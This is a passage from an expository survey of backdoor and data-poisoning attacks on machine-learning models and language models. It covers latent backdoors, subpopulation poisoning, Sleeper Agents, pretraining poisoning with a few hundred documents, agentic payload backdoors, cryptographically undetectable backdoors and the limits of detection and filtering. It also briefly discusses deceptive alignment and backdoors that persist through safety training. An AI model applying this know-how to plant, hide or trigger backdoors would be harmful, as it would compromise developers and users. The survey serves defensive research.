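$$L\big(F_w(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F^{K}_w(x_\Delta),\, \phi\big),$$

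where $D$ measures the difference and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term preserves correct answers on ordinary images. The attacker then puts the network's original last layer back, so that it lists only celebrities again, and publishes it. When the company trains new last layers on photographs of its staff, the network learns that these internal values mean this employee. The company has then completed what Yao and colleagues call a latent backdoor.

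They tested it on four tasks, with the following results in per cent. The attacker had 3 to 50 images of the target, except in the last column, where the attacker had one.

| Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy from an honest network | Success rate with one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 46.6 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 70.1 |
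| Faces | 100 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 92.4 |
| Irises | 100 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 78.6 |

Yao and colleagues call the clean accuracies comparable. That is true of three tasks, but the face network lost 5.6 points.

The attacker never sees the victim's data and takes no part in the victim's training. The attack depends on the victim leaving the early layers unchanged, which the attacker can encourage in the instructions that come with the model. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only retraining more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, though this may reduce accuracy.

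A defender who inspects the published network can't find the target label in it, because the label doesn't exist yet. The attacker therefore wants to maximise $O_A(D_{val}, U(w'))$ instead of $O_A(D_{val}, w')$, where $U$ stands for whatever training the victim does later. Yao and colleagues point out that an attacker could even plant such a backdoor for a target that might be worth attacking in a few years.

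### What attackers want from a classifier

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attacker's goal by two sets of inputs, one where the attacker wants to do damage and one where the network should keep working as before. In an availability attack, the first set is all the data and the second is empty. In a backdoor attack, the first set is the triggered inputs, $D_{trig}$, and the second is the ordinary inputs, $D_{clean}$.

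The description leaves open which wrong answers the attacker wants. Very often it is one target label for every input. For this goal, Turner and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\Pr\big[F_w(x_\Delta) = y_{target} \mid y \neq y_{target}\big].$$

The condition on the right excludes inputs that belong to the target class anyway, which the 2018 paper's sentence results did not do.

The attacker can also make the wrong answer depend on the right one. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read each handwritten digit as the next one up whenever the trigger was present, so that a 3 became a 4. The network gave the attacker's answer on all but 0.56% of the triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor. To do this, the network must still recognise the digit correctly when the trigger is present. The triggered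 errors are spread over all ten labels, so a defender looking for one dominant label among the errors would not find it.

In the attack that Jagielski and colleagues propose, nobody adds anything to the input. The attacker picks a group within the natural data, called a subpopulation, and tries to make the network fail on that group alone. Let $g(x)$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, $F_w$ the honest network and $F_{w'}$ the poisoned one. The target damage is the increase in the error rate within the group:

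$$\Pr\big[F_{w'}(x) \neq y \mid g(x)=1\big] - \Pr\big[F_{w}(x) \neq y \mid g(x)=1\big].$$

The collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with $g(x)=0$. The attacker wants to do a lot of damage to the target group and little collateral damage. This is not strictly Trojaning, since there is no trigger. It is closer to targeted poisoning, except that it has to work on members of the group that the attacker has never seen. But it leaves the defender in a similar position, with a network whose good overall accuracy hides the failures.

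The attacker can add points to the training set but can't see the rest of it. They need their own dataset from a similar source to find groups of inputs that a network represents similarly. They then add members of one group to the training set with a wrong label. With 126 such points, Jagielski and colleagues raised the error on one CIFAR-10 group to 74%, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.

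Results like this come from the most vulnerable groups. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a network that predicts from demographic data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They added as many poisoned points as the group had members. The error rate rose by 46.7 points in the worst-affected group, but by an average of 14.8 points across the ten worst-affected groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that susceptibility also varies widely between groups on the same dataset under stronger attacks, so an attacker targeting a particular group may have much less success than the results for the most vulnerable groups would suggest. That paper also defines the goal more broadly, as either raising the group's error rate or getting a particular output for it, so two attackers could target the same group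 for different purposes.

Some attackers want any bad output when a cue appears, rather than a specific one. One example is Gu and colleagues' yellow square, which produced random wrong labels, and another is an attack on language models.

### Conditional behaviour in language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output is not limited to a list of labels, so the attacker's target behaviour can be almost anything the model can write, including computer code.

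In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on such backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then act maliciously. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to bring out bad behaviour so it can be trained away. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, and so better at hiding the behaviour. Here, too, the attacker's objective depends on $U(w')$, where $U$ is the developer's safety training.

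Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, but did not insert them during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, mostly on text from the public web, and is when outsiders have the best chance of inserting poisoned text. Souly and colleagues, who worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how much of it an outsider would need at that stage.

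Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share means more documents. For the largest model in the 2025 study, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. They tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

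They measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

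Souly and colleagues also tested two goals less crude than making a model produce gibberish. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples switching from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

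The results make poisoning look more practical for an outsider than it would if the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, but Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models further on clean text, the success rate slowly fell, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a real developer would do afterwards. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker's text would have to get past the developer's selection and filtering of web pages, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) emphasises. According to that paper, earlier work on poisoning pretraining data concentrated on a few small sources, such as Wikipedia, which supplies only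 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines survival through later training, with a more demanding target behaviour. The attacker wants a model that is working at a computer's command line to output a chosen payload when the trigger appears. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, so the experiment does not test whether a constant number of documents is enough. The models then went through three further stages of training. In a test with a rare string as the trigger, the more successful of two poison designs gave these success rates, in per cent:

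| Model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After all later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 billion | 1.1 | 16.2 | 12.5 |

In the two larger models, the backdoor became more effective after fine-tuning, probably because a model fresh from pretraining is still poor at following instructions, including the hidden one. A developer who tested for the backdoor before fine-tuning would have seen very little of it. The figures are uncertain, with an interval of 1.9% to 22.4% around the last figure, and the other poison design never succeeded in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Still, models without poison never produced the payload, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. A success rate of 12.5% could be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

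Attackers who can alter the later training data may need to poison very few examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate of over 90% on prompts with the trigger and close to zero on prompts without it.

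### Methods and goals compared

The table sorts the experiments by method and goal. An empty cell means that none of the experiments described so far made that combination.

| Method | One label for every input | Label depends on the true class | Errors in a natural group | Bad output on a cue | Chosen behaviour in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Turner and colleagues | Gu and colleagues (digits) | Jagielski and colleagues | Gu and colleagues (random labels), Souly and colleagues (gibberish) | Souly and colleagues (German, harmful requests) |
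| Changed weights in a finished model | Liu and colleagues | | | Gu and colleagues (strengthened neurons) | |
| Added module | Tang and colleagues | | | | |
| Backdoor that passes through the victim's retraining | Yao and colleagues | | | Gu and colleagues (Swedish signs) | |

Attackers who poison training data have pursued all five goals, often with hardly any change in procedure. To switch goals, Gu and colleagues changed only the labels on the altered images, and Souly and colleagues changed mainly the text that followed the trigger. In the formula for the attacker's problem, the method determines what the attacker can change, which $\phi(D)$ expresses for poisoned data. The attacker can separately choose the goal, which $O_A$ expresses.

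The method can still rule some goals out. TrojanNet takes only sixteen pixels as input, so its output can't depend on whether the image shows a 3 or a 4. A defender who discovered the module could feed it all 65,536 possible black-and-white patterns and list the label each one produces. But in the version with a trigger for each of 1,000 classes, the list would contain every label, and the defender still wouldn't know which of them the attacker intended to use.

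## Why can the defender not simply work out what the attacker wants?

To write down a Trojan attacker's objective, a defender would need to know the trigger, the target behaviour, the inputs or victims the attacker plans to use it on, how much the attacker cares about staying hidden, and what the attack costs. These five unknowns fit into one formula for the attacker's payoff:

$$-L\big(\{(x_\Delta, t(x)) : x \in S\},\, w'\big) \;-\; \mu\, L(D_{clean}, w') \;-\; c.$$

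Here $t(x)$ is the answer the attacker wants for the triggered input $x_\Delta$, $S$ is the set of inputs the attacker cares about, $\mu$ is the weight on staying hidden, and $c$ is the cost. The first two terms are the Trojan version of $O_A$, with $D_{trig}$ split into its components. The cost determines which attacks are worth carrying out, but it is not strictly part of $O_A$ because it depends on how the attacker altered the network, not on the resulting network.

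Jin and colleagues describe a poisoning attack only by its target label, its trigger, and the function that inserts the trigger into the data. Someone could repeat an attack from this description without knowing its purpose. One attacker might want a particular car to run a particular stop sign, while another wants to make stop signs unreliable across a whole city. Both could use the yellow square with the label "speed limit", and their networks could have identical weights. A defender would protect one junction against the first attacker and every junction against the second, but could not tell by examining the network which of them had made it.

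### What the defender can observe

Some defenders have the training data, some have the trained weights, and some can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The table shows what each kind of defender could learn about the five unknowns.

| Unknown | From the training data | From the weights | From queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Visible in poisoned examples, if there are any and the defender finds them | Only by searching for it | Only by happening to send it |
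| Target behaviour | Labels or text on the poisoned examples | By running the model on the trigger, once found | By running the model on the trigger, once found |
| Inputs or victims | Which inputs the attacker altered | Which inputs the trigger works on | Which inputs the trigger works on, once found |
| Weight on staying hidden | Hints, such as few poisoned examples or correct labels | Hints, such as high clean accuracy | Hints, such as high clean accuracy |
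| Cost | Number of poisoned examples | Very little | Nothing |

Some attacks leave no trace in the training data, which otherwise looks like the best source. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* that checking the owner's dataset cannot detect the 2018 Trojaning attack or Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor. Every entry in the row for victims describes what the attacker did or what the trigger can do, but the attacker may intend to use the trigger on far fewer inputs than it can affect.

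### Why ordinary testing finds so little

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a dishonest firm much like the one in Gu and colleagues' scenario. A bank pays the firm to train a network for approving loans. The firm builds in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, and sells this service to applicants. The bank's test applications don't contain those changes, so its tests don't reveal the backdoor.

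The chance of finding a Trojan by random testing is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of the inputs in the test distribution carry the trigger, then $n$ independent tests include at least one such input with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each test has probability $p = 10^{-9}$ of containing the trigger, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The defender would need about 3 billion tests for a 95% chance. If the trigger never occurs in the test distribution, as with the stickers in Gu and colleagues' experiment, $p$ is zero and no number of tests from that distribution will include it.

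Even if a test happens to include the trigger, the defender may not notice it. Gu and colleagues' road-sign network was wrong 10% of the time without a backdoor. At that rate, a million tests would produce about 100,000 ordinary mistakes, and a single mistake caused by the trigger would look like any other.

Trying every possible trigger would take a defender too long. Even a greyscale patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, has $256^9$ patterns, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. At a billion tests per second, trying them all in one position on one image would take about 150,000 years.

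There are too many possible triggers for the defender to search blindly, but a guided search is often feasible. A network that responds to one patch will usually respond to similar ones, so the defender doesn't have to find the exact pattern. A defender who has the weights can also calculate which small changes to a candidate pattern bring the output closer to a given label, and keep making them. Trigger inversion recovers many triggers this way.

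### Poisoned data can fit several objectives

Suppose a defender searches the training set and finds fifty stop signs with a yellow square at the bottom and the label "speed limit". The attacker may want the model to misread stop signs, or may want it to read any sign with a square as a speed limit sign. In the second case, the attacker may have used stop signs because they were easy to photograph. The trigger might be the square's colour, shape or position. Similarly, if poisoned documents all contain the same two odd phrases, the defender can't tell from the documents whether either phrase would work alone.

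The poisoned examples determine $t(x)$ only for the inputs the defender has found, so any two objectives that agree on those inputs fit the examples equally well. The defender can train a network on the poisoned data and test how it responds to other signs. This shows what the Trojan does, but not which of its effects the attacker wanted.

The evidence is even weaker when the labels are correct. Turner and colleagues label all their poisoned bird images as birds, so a defender who notices the odd pattern on some of them could mistake it for a watermark.

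The defender may not even be able to tell whether there was an attacker. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, without changing any labels. A network trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph. A network trained on the unmodified dataset answered "tennis ball" when they pasted a small tennis ball onto pictures of other things. They also cite an earlier finding that antlers push networks trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer".

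Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features unless the defender assumes something about the natural data or the attack. They support this with examples and argument, not a theorem. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) define detection statistically and prove a related result, that no detector can work against every adversary unless the set of possible data values is very small. They stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios if the method accounts for the adversary, explicitly or implicitly.

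Xu and colleagues' detector relies on an implicit assumption about what attackers do. They describe it as making no assumptions about the attack strategy, but it learns to recognise Trojaned networks from a large set of examples, and they have to choose a distribution of triggers and target behaviours from which to make those examples. The assumption may be a mild one, since the detector also did well on some kinds of attack that were not in the set.

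Khaddaj and colleagues propose a guess of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ other examples with that feature were in the training set. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

For an attack to work, a small number of poisoned examples must have a large effect, so a successful trigger should be strong for at least some $k$. To estimate strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks per attack, each on a random half of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. They measured how well the estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was at least 97 for seven attacks and 60.9 for the eighth.

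In the failed case, 5% of the training images were poisoned. Even half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random samples of 30% instead, the score rose to 99.3. They found the problem by looking at how the networks treated the poisoned images, which a defender could not do without already knowing which images were poisoned. A defender would therefore have to guess roughly how many images the attacker could poison, which is one of the five unknowns. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes another method that depends on the amount of poison. Under certain assumptions, adversarial training can detect poisoned examples if the training set contains enough of them.

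The strongest feature in a dataset might be a natural one rather than the attacker's trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first. That is sensible if the goal is to clean the dataset, but a defender who wants to learn the attacker's objective could end up studying a feature that nobody planted.

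### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Guided search works on many Trojans, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can design one on which it must fail. In their terms, a backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even with a complete description of the model. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

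The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that the holder of a secret key can compute for any message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues treat one part of the model's input as a message and another part as a possible signature. They add a component that checks the signature and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. The attacker sets off the backdoor by computing the signature for the message part and writing it into the input.

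This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone with the weights may well find the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. That person would then know there was a backdoor and could probably work out what it does to the answer, but still could not create an input that triggers it. Seeing inputs the attacker has already used would not help them create new ones.

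The white-box construction hides even the existence of the backdoor. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like a normal distribution but contains a secret pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret key to $x$ shifts each $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by a whole number plus about a half. The whole number has no effect on the cosine, and $\cos(2\pi(u + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, so every term in the sum changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer.

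The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish these numbers from untampered ones, a defender would need an efficient solution to lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The trigger is less well protected than in the signature construction, because the attacker adds the same key to every input. A defender who saw one input before and after the change could subtract the original from the changed version to get the key.

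It follows that no efficient method can reliably determine the attacker's objective from the weights of such a network. A method that did this would find an objective in Trojaned networks and none in clean ones, so it could tell them apart.

How far this extends to the networks people use is less clear. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors survive further training, and whether any natural training method allows a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and also can't be copied from examples. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks and requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks and reports that defences that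 examine the weights failed against it, but does not prove full white-box undetectability.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to the cosine construction. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor's owner gains little from it even if it is undetectable.

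One construction works for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer generates the matrix together with a secret vector $z$ that the matrix maps almost to zero. The inputs $x$ and $x + z$ then give nearly the same output, however different they are. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

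The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even a defender with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart, at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor does less than a typical Trojan because it makes two inputs look alike to the network but does not force a chosen label.

Bogdanov and colleagues note that honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power could find a pair, but could not tell from the weights whether the trainer had known about it, and that knowledge is what makes the network backdoored.

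### Why poisoning gives the defender more to work with

These constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers can't get the same protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ should set off the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training procedure takes examples labelled according to $V$ and produces a network that misbehaves when $V(x) = 1$. This procedure learns $V$ from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run it too and learn $V$ equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn $V$, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

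Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to write a fixed phrase when a list of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023, met a secret condition. The easy condition was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. For the hard condition, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained on 10,000 lists that met the condition, and the defender trained on the same number of examples. The table gives each side's accuracy on new lists, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

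| Condition | Attacker's model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86 to 94 | 85 to 93 |
| Hard | 50 to 51 | 48 to 51 |

Both conditions were secret, so keeping a rule secret does not by itself make it hard to reconstruct.

The defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples. Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has them, and Kaneko names getting them as the remaining barrier. In another experiment, the trigger required $k$ strings to all appear in the text, and the defender used an existing trigger-inversion method on the backdoored model to find likely examples. With one or two strings, these examples were as good as correctly labelled ones. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

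The proof also does not cover attacks like Turner and colleagues', where every label is correct and the images contain the information about the trigger. Where the proof does apply, a defender who reconstructs $V$ knows when the Trojan acts, but still has to guess which victims the attacker had in mind and how much the attacker would give up to stay hidden.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

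A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
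4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the complete function but doesn't know what it looked like before any change. The random choice in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input, and the attacker may choose both functions after seeing the trigger. The attacker can let $f$ answer 1 on the trigger and $f^*$ answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender sees a function that answers 1 on one random input, along with another random input, and can do no better than guess.

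With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible they are. To achieve this chance, the defender repeatedly takes a small random sample of inputs with the function's own answers and predicts from it what the answer to the suspicious input should be. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most samples miss it, so the predictions tend to match the honest function. If most of them disagree with the answer that the function gives, the defender rejects the input.

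A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, even though it makes ordinary testing useless. With the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof, a class with $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of success. But with $d = 10^8$, even $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ is too large for the proof to guarantee anything better than guessing. Kaneko notes that a related bound is loose for current language models because $d$ is so large.

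The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also show that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical programs, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Whether circuits with only a few layers have an efficient defence is an open question.

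For decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence much faster than learning. In a tree of limited size, few uniformly random inputs reach a very deep branch. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve such a branch, so the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes, and doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. They hope for similar defences for other kinds of function but have few examples so far.

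None of these guarantees covers an attacker who chooses the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square. The guarantees also assume that somebody inserted the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, a possible failure in which an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to stop when there are none. A defender who found such behaviour could easily mistake it for a Trojan, even though it came from ordinary training and there was no attacker's objective to approximate.

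## When is the contest between a poisoner and a defender zero-sum?

The contest is closest to zero-sum in an availability attack, where the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and the defender wants it to make fewer.

### One test loss for both sides

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), the attacker sees $n$ clean training examples and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones. The defender then removes outliers and trains a model on what is left. The attacker wants the model to have a high loss on new examples from the same source as the clean data, and the defender wants that loss to be low.

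Their defender has two filters, both based on the centroid of each class, which is the average position of its examples. The sphere filter removes points too far from their class's centroid in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that pass both filters.

Because the two sides fight over one number, Steinhardt and colleagues could estimate how bad the worst attack would be without trying every attack. They replaced the test loss with the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned points can only increase the total. With $D_T$ for the clean data and $D_c$ for the poison, the worst case is

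$$M = \max_{D_c \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} L(D_T \cup D_c,\, w).$$

Letting the defender fix the weights before the attacker moves can only help the attacker, so it gives an upper limit on $M$. Against fixed weights, the attacker's best plan is to find the single point in $\mathcal{F}$ with the highest loss and add it over and over:

$$M \le \min_{w} \Big[ \frac{1}{n} L(D_T, w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y) \Big],$$

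where $\ell$ is the loss on one point. For a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, the order of moves makes little difference. The same calculation then produces both the limit and an attack that nearly reaches it.

With the true centroids, the filters worked well on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. With 30% poison, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%, and their calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The filters were also much weaker when the defender had to compute the centroids from poisoned data, because the attacker could move the centroids. The error on the digits then reached 40% with 30% poison.

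The limits apply only to ordinary inputs, so they don't rule out a Trojan.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, call the contest a zero-sum game over the error on a test set that the attacker knows in advance. In one of their examples, an attacker wants a fake-news detector to accept every website from a certain domain. That attacker would choose the test set to suit the goal, and Koh and colleagues concede that a defender who doesn't know the goal wouldn't have the test set. Their experiments avoid this problem by drawing the test set from the same distribution as the clean training data. With 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and the error on IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%, despite the outlier filters they tested.

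### Where to put the poison and how tightly to filter

If a defender always uses the same filter, the attacker can easily evade it by placing the poison just inside the filter's boundary. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) lets the defender choose among filters, and Ou developed the model further in a 2020 thesis.

The attacker has a fixed number of poisoned points and decides how far from the centre of a class to put them. A plan $S_a = \{[r_1, n_1], [r_2, n_2], \ldots\}$ means $n_1$ points within radius $r_1$, $n_2$ within $r_2$, and so on, each placed to do as much harm as possible. The defender picks a radius $\theta$ and removes every point outside it. The payoff is

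$$U(S_a, \theta) = E(S_a, \theta) + \Gamma(\theta).$$

$E$ is the damage from poison that survives the filter, and it tends to grow with the radius because points far from the centre can distort the model more. $\Gamma$ is the harm from losing the genuine data that the filter removes, and it grows as the filter tightens. The attacker gains $U$ and the defender loses the same amount.

The attacker's payoff therefore includes $\Gamma$ as well as $E$. Ou assumes that all damage done by the filter benefits the attacker, and argues that a model with fewer genuine examples depends more on whatever poison survives. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants low accuracy by any means. An attacker with a narrower aim may gain nothing when the filter discards genuine data, and then the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

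Ou treats the two moves as simultaneous, even though the attacker poisons the data before the defender filters it. The defender can't work out $S_a$ from the mixed data, and the attacker can't foresee $\theta$, so neither can respond to the other's actual choice.

### Why a single filter setting is rarely stable

A made-up example with two radii is enough to show the problem. Suppose that poison placed far out costs the model 12 points of accuracy if it survives, and poison placed near the centre costs 4. A wide filter removes nothing. A tight filter removes the far poison but costs 3 points in lost genuine data. The attacker's payoffs are then:

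| | Wide filter | Tight filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poison far out | 12 | 3 |
| Poison near the centre | 4 | 7 |

As in matching pennies, one player always wants to change strategy. If the defender uses the wide filter, the attacker puts the poison far out. The defender then prefers the tight filter, so the attacker moves the poison inwards. The tight filter now removes only genuine data, so the defender goes back to the wide one and the cycle starts again.

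Ou and Samavi analyse this cycle for a continuous range of radii. Let $T_a$ be the radius inside which poison does not benefit the attacker, and $T_d$ the radius below which tightening the filter hurts the defender more than it helps. A pure equilibrium, in which neither side randomises, requires $T_a = T_d$. The defender can then tighten the filter to the radius where poison becomes harmless, and the attacker cannot gain by moving the poison. In the table, this would happen if poison near the centre did no damage. The bottom row would be 0 and 3, and the defender could use the tight filter every time and never lose more than 3.

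If $T_d$ is larger than $T_a$, the defender stops tightening the filter while the poison is still harmful. Opening the filter again becomes the better response, and the attacker moves the poison back out. $T_a$ can't be larger than $T_d$, because a defender gains nothing by tightening the filter into the region where poison does no harm.

The 2019 paper's abstract claims a proof that no pure equilibrium exists, but its proposition is only that one is very unlikely. The thesis gives the condition $T_a = T_d$ and concludes from it that a filter with a pure equilibrium must be a very effective defence, since it can remove the attacker's reason to poison with an acceptable loss.

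### Mixing filters

In the example, the defender does better by choosing the filter at random. If the defender picks the wide filter with probability $p$, the attacker can expect $12p + 3(1-p)$ from far poison and $4p + 7(1-p)$ from near poison. Both equal 6 at $p = 1/3$. With the best fixed choice, the tight filter, the defender could lose 7.

The cost of lost data is the same whichever radius the attacker chooses, so the attacker need only compare the damage that the poison is likely to do. Far poison does 12 points of damage a third of the time, and near poison does 4 points every time. Ou and Samavi prove a general form of this condition. At every radius $r$ that the defender uses,

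$$E(r) \cdot \Pr[\theta \ge r] \quad \text{has the same value.}$$

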